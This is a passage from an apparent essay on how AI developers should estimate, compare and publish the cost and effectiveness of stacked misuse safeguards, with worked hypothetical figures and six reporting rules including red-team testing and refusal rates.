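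Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes, for example, that attackers will make the same requests in the same order despite the safeguards. They say that some of its six assumptions are false, without specifying which, but that all six can be set to err on the side of overstating the risk. They also warn that too much caution would burden companies needlessly. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

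Choosing safeguards by their stand-alone figures requires assumptions, just as costing the whole set does, but nobody has to write them down. A developer that already has A and expects B to stop 75 more attempts is assuming that the two never block the same attempts, even though A lets only 20 through. Adding up separate overheads assumes that no safeguard changes how much work another does. Comparing costs per blocked attack assumes that every attack matters equally.

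This reply doesn't make estimates of total risk accurate, but we don't need accurate estimates to choose between sets. If attackers made 1,000 attempts instead of 100, in the same proportions, A and C would still stop more than A and B. C is also still the better addition to A if it stops more than 8 of the remaining 20 attempts, so the measured 12 could be a third too high without changing the decision. Whether the set meets a yearly limit is much less certain, because ten times as many attempts would mean ten times as many successes.

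Developers should therefore publish the range of assumptions under which their choice stays the same. If a small change in the mix of attacks would make B better than C, buyers and regulators need to know that more than they need an exact price.

### Rules for publishing a cost figure

A single overhead percentage is still useful, provided the developer publishes enough with it for others to judge whether it applies to them:

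1. State what the percentage is a share of, for which model and what kind of traffic. Give the cost of building, testing and maintaining the safeguard as well as running it.
2. List the safeguards that were already in place, and give the total cost and the success rate of attacks with and without the new one.
3. Report how many harmless requests the whole system refuses, including requests from the groups it affects most, such as chemists.
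4. When removing a safeguard for a test, say what the system did with the traffic it would have checked. Run the test again with the safeguard in place but its answer fixed, first to "harmful" and then to "harmless". Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recommend reporting how much of the traffic that reaches it is harmful.
5. Let attackers work against the assembled system, and try the same attacks on the unprotected model.
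6. Date the result, and repeat the tests after changing the model or any of its safeguards.

For C, a developer following these rules might write: "In June, adding C to a model already protected by A cost $2 million a year, including upkeep. Successful attacks fell from 20 to 8 in 100 when attackers knew about both safeguards, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.2 to 0.3 percent." A developer that already had both A and B would then know that it needed to run its own test. In the invented example, C would stop another 11 in 100 attempts for that developer, compared with 12 for the first, but if B had covered the same weakness as C, C could have stopped almost none.
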